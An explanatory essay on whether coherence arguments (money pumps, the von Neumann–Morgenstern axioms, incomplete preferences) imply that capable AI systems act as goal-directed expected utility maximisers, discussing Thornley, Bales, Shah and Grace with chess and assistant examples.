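Suppose this person has an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent for any swap they prefer. They pay to exchange the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. They now have an apple again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds, they have an apple and one cent. Economists call this sequence of trades a money pump. The trader has followed a dominated strategy, since refusing every trade would have left them with the same fruit and more money.

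In a game, circular preferences can lose a player turns rather than money. A chess program with circular preferences about where its king should stand could move the king around a triangle of squares and end up where it began, giving its opponent three free moves.

Trading at inconsistent rates can cause the same kind of loss. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

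The essay applies the idea to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant when he could buy ten such machines, he saves one life instead of 30. To avoid such losses, he has to spend as if each life had a consistent price, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget. He need not have a price in mind or value money for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a chess engine should save a second of clock time for a later move if it would help more there than it does now.

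### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences a utility function can describe. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome with a known probability. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
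- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also prefers a chance $p$ of $X$ to the same chance of $Y$ when the alternative in both cases is the same lottery $Z$. Here $p$ is greater than 0 and less than 1.

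An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can build the utility function for a chess player in a tournament by giving a win a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between a win and a loss is as good to the player as a guaranteed draw. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of a win, the draw gets a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace a draw with that gamble in any lottery. A 60 per cent chance of a draw and a 40 per cent chance of a loss is therefore as good as a 42 per cent chance of a win, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of winning in this way, and so compare any two of them.

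The numbers are not unique, because doubling them all or adding 5 to each leaves every preference unchanged. The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent wants.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

Many writers on AI connect this theorem to money pumps. They argue that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A sufficiently capable AI system won't follow dominated strategies, they argue, because it could do better by its own standards. They conclude that such a system will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

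*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the circular trades as one of many results that lead to the same conclusion. It grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but suggests that people may be unable to spot a powerful system's mistakes.

A money pump can exploit someone whose preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose a person prefers an apple to a pear, but prefers a ticket that gives a pear if a coin lands heads to one that gives an apple on heads. Both tickets give nothing on tails. The person starts with the apple ticket and pays a cent to swap it for the pear ticket. If the coin lands heads, they pay another cent to swap the pear for an apple. They end up two cents poorer on heads and one cent poorer on tails than if they had kept the apple ticket.

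### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the argument's first premise. Of the theorems that people usually cite, von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Leonard Savage's similar one are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

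Thornley focuses on completeness because an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be an expected utility maximiser, and because the most careful money-pump arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose a program that designs computer chips has no preference between a fast layout and one that runs cool. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement to the fast layout would make it prefer that layout, but if its preferences have a gap, it may still have no preference.

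Such a gap seems to make a loss possible. Let $A$ be the fast layout, $A^-$ a slightly slower version of it, and $B$ the cool layout. The program prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. It can turn down $A$ to choose between $B$ and $A^-$, and then take $A^-$. It then ends up with $A^-$ when it could have had $A$, which it prefers.

Unlike the fruit trader, the program can follow its preferences without making this mistake, because it could take $B$ at the second choice without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley proposes a general policy of never choosing an option worse than one you previously turned down. The policy also rules out Alice's last trade, which would leave her with as many oranges as she started with and fewer apples.

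He argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what choices are coming, and it can plan ahead. Such an agent turns down $A$ only if at least one later option is not worse than $A$, so the policy always leaves it something to choose. The policy also never forces the agent to choose an option $Y$ over an option $X$ that it prefers. If the policy rules out $X$ because $X$ is worse than $A$, then by transitivity $Y$ is also worse than $A$, so the policy rules out $Y$ too.

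This seems to me a decisive objection to the claim that a theorem rules out incomplete preferences, though it does not show that real systems will have them. It matters little for board games, because wins, draws and losses are already completely ordered. Incomplete preferences are more likely in a recommendation system that has to balance revenue against well-being.

### Costs and benefits of avoiding exploitation

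The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument, but thinks its failure is instructive. He points out that no known money pump exploits agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, in exchange for a better ordinary outcome. It may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, just as it would to avoid a 1 per cent risk. The agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though the payment may look foolish.

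He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible money pump. A weakness harms an agent only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Removing every inconsistency takes effort that might do more good elsewhere, and exact expected utility calculations become intractable when there are too many possibilities.

Company boards show that inconsistent decision-makers can survive competition. If one member ranks three plans $X$, $Y$, $Z$, another ranks them $Y$, $Z$, $X$, and the third ranks them $Z$, $X$, $Y$, a majority prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$, and $Z$ to $X$. Three evaluation networks voting on chess moves could produce the same cycle. Averaging their scores would prevent this because each move would then have a single score, though that score could still be wrong.

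Bales adds that satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against most of the ways people take advantage of one another, such as supplying false information. KataGo's attackers, for example, exploited it without a money pump.

He concludes that a weaker claim is more plausible, namely that development may push systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This fits the chess engines, whose large inconsistencies are rare in positions from master games.

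### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah's objection would apply even if the argument succeeded. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that some utility function fits any policy whatever. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action, and set

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

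The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. This is a general form of the trick that made a table of random noughts and crosses moves look optimal. It also works for a program that chooses its moves with a random number generator, if we treat the generator's output as part of what has happened. A function that gives every outcome the same utility also makes any policy optimal, because all actions are then equally good. Random play is therefore consistent in this broad sense, so this kind of consistency cannot explain why pursuing an objective beats random play.

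One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers a world without chance and assigns value only to the final state. Under that restriction, some behaviour fits no useful utility function. Suppose a program can choose between a certain win and a certain loss in two different positions, and it takes the win in one and the loss in the other. If only the result counts, the first choice requires a win to be worth at least as much as a loss, and the second requires the reverse. Any function that fits must therefore give both the same value, so it explains neither choice.

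*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but adds a test of whether a utility function is a useful description of a system. A utility function for a robot that only twitches takes longer to state than a plain description of the twitching and predicts nothing more, whereas "it prefers winning" is a short description of a strong chess program and predicts a lot.

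These replies are compatible with Shah's main point that we need some further reason to expect a system to pursue outcomes. He disputes only the claim that intelligence by itself makes a system goal-directed, and treats whether people will build such systems as a separate question. In narrow systems, the further reason is that designers choose the objective or the reward, although even a correct reward may not make a system pursue the intended outcome, as in CoinRun.

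### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, and that it is more useful to ask what is likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, but the system may still be working against its actual preferences.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes and has more restricted hours than the original $5 one. Someone could claim that this sequence of purchases was the program's goal. But if the goal was to get a good membership and save money, both the program and the people who built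 it have a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because inconsistent efforts cancel out. If two people who want to go to different places keep taking turns at the wheel, they won't get far in either direction. A system that becomes more consistent will probably keep roughly the same aims and waste less effort, rather than acquire a strange new goal of performing one exact sequence of actions.

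She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, a system can correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, has enough to lose from it, wants to avoid that loss, and can change its preferences. A chess engine does none of this during a game. Any pressure on it comes from training and from developers who keep the versions that win more often, so the more games an inconsistency loses, the stronger the pressure to remove it.

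### What consistency adds in a narrow system

A program has 100 steps to get as far to the right along a line as it can. If it always steps right, it finishes 100 steps from the start. If it switches its preferred direction after every step, it finishes where it began. Random steps typically leave it about 8 steps away, equally often on either side, so its average gain is zero. If it steps right 60 per cent of the time, it gains 20 steps on average, so it can make progress without being perfectly consistent.

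A program that consistently steps left finishes 100 steps in the wrong direction. It can satisfy all four axioms, and nobody can run a money pump on it, yet it does far worse than the random walker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes consistent preferences as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside whether an agent's values are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. In a narrow system, those values and beliefs determine the sign and size of $r$. With ten moves averaging 40 points and a standard deviation of 10, a program that always picks the worst move earns 24.6.
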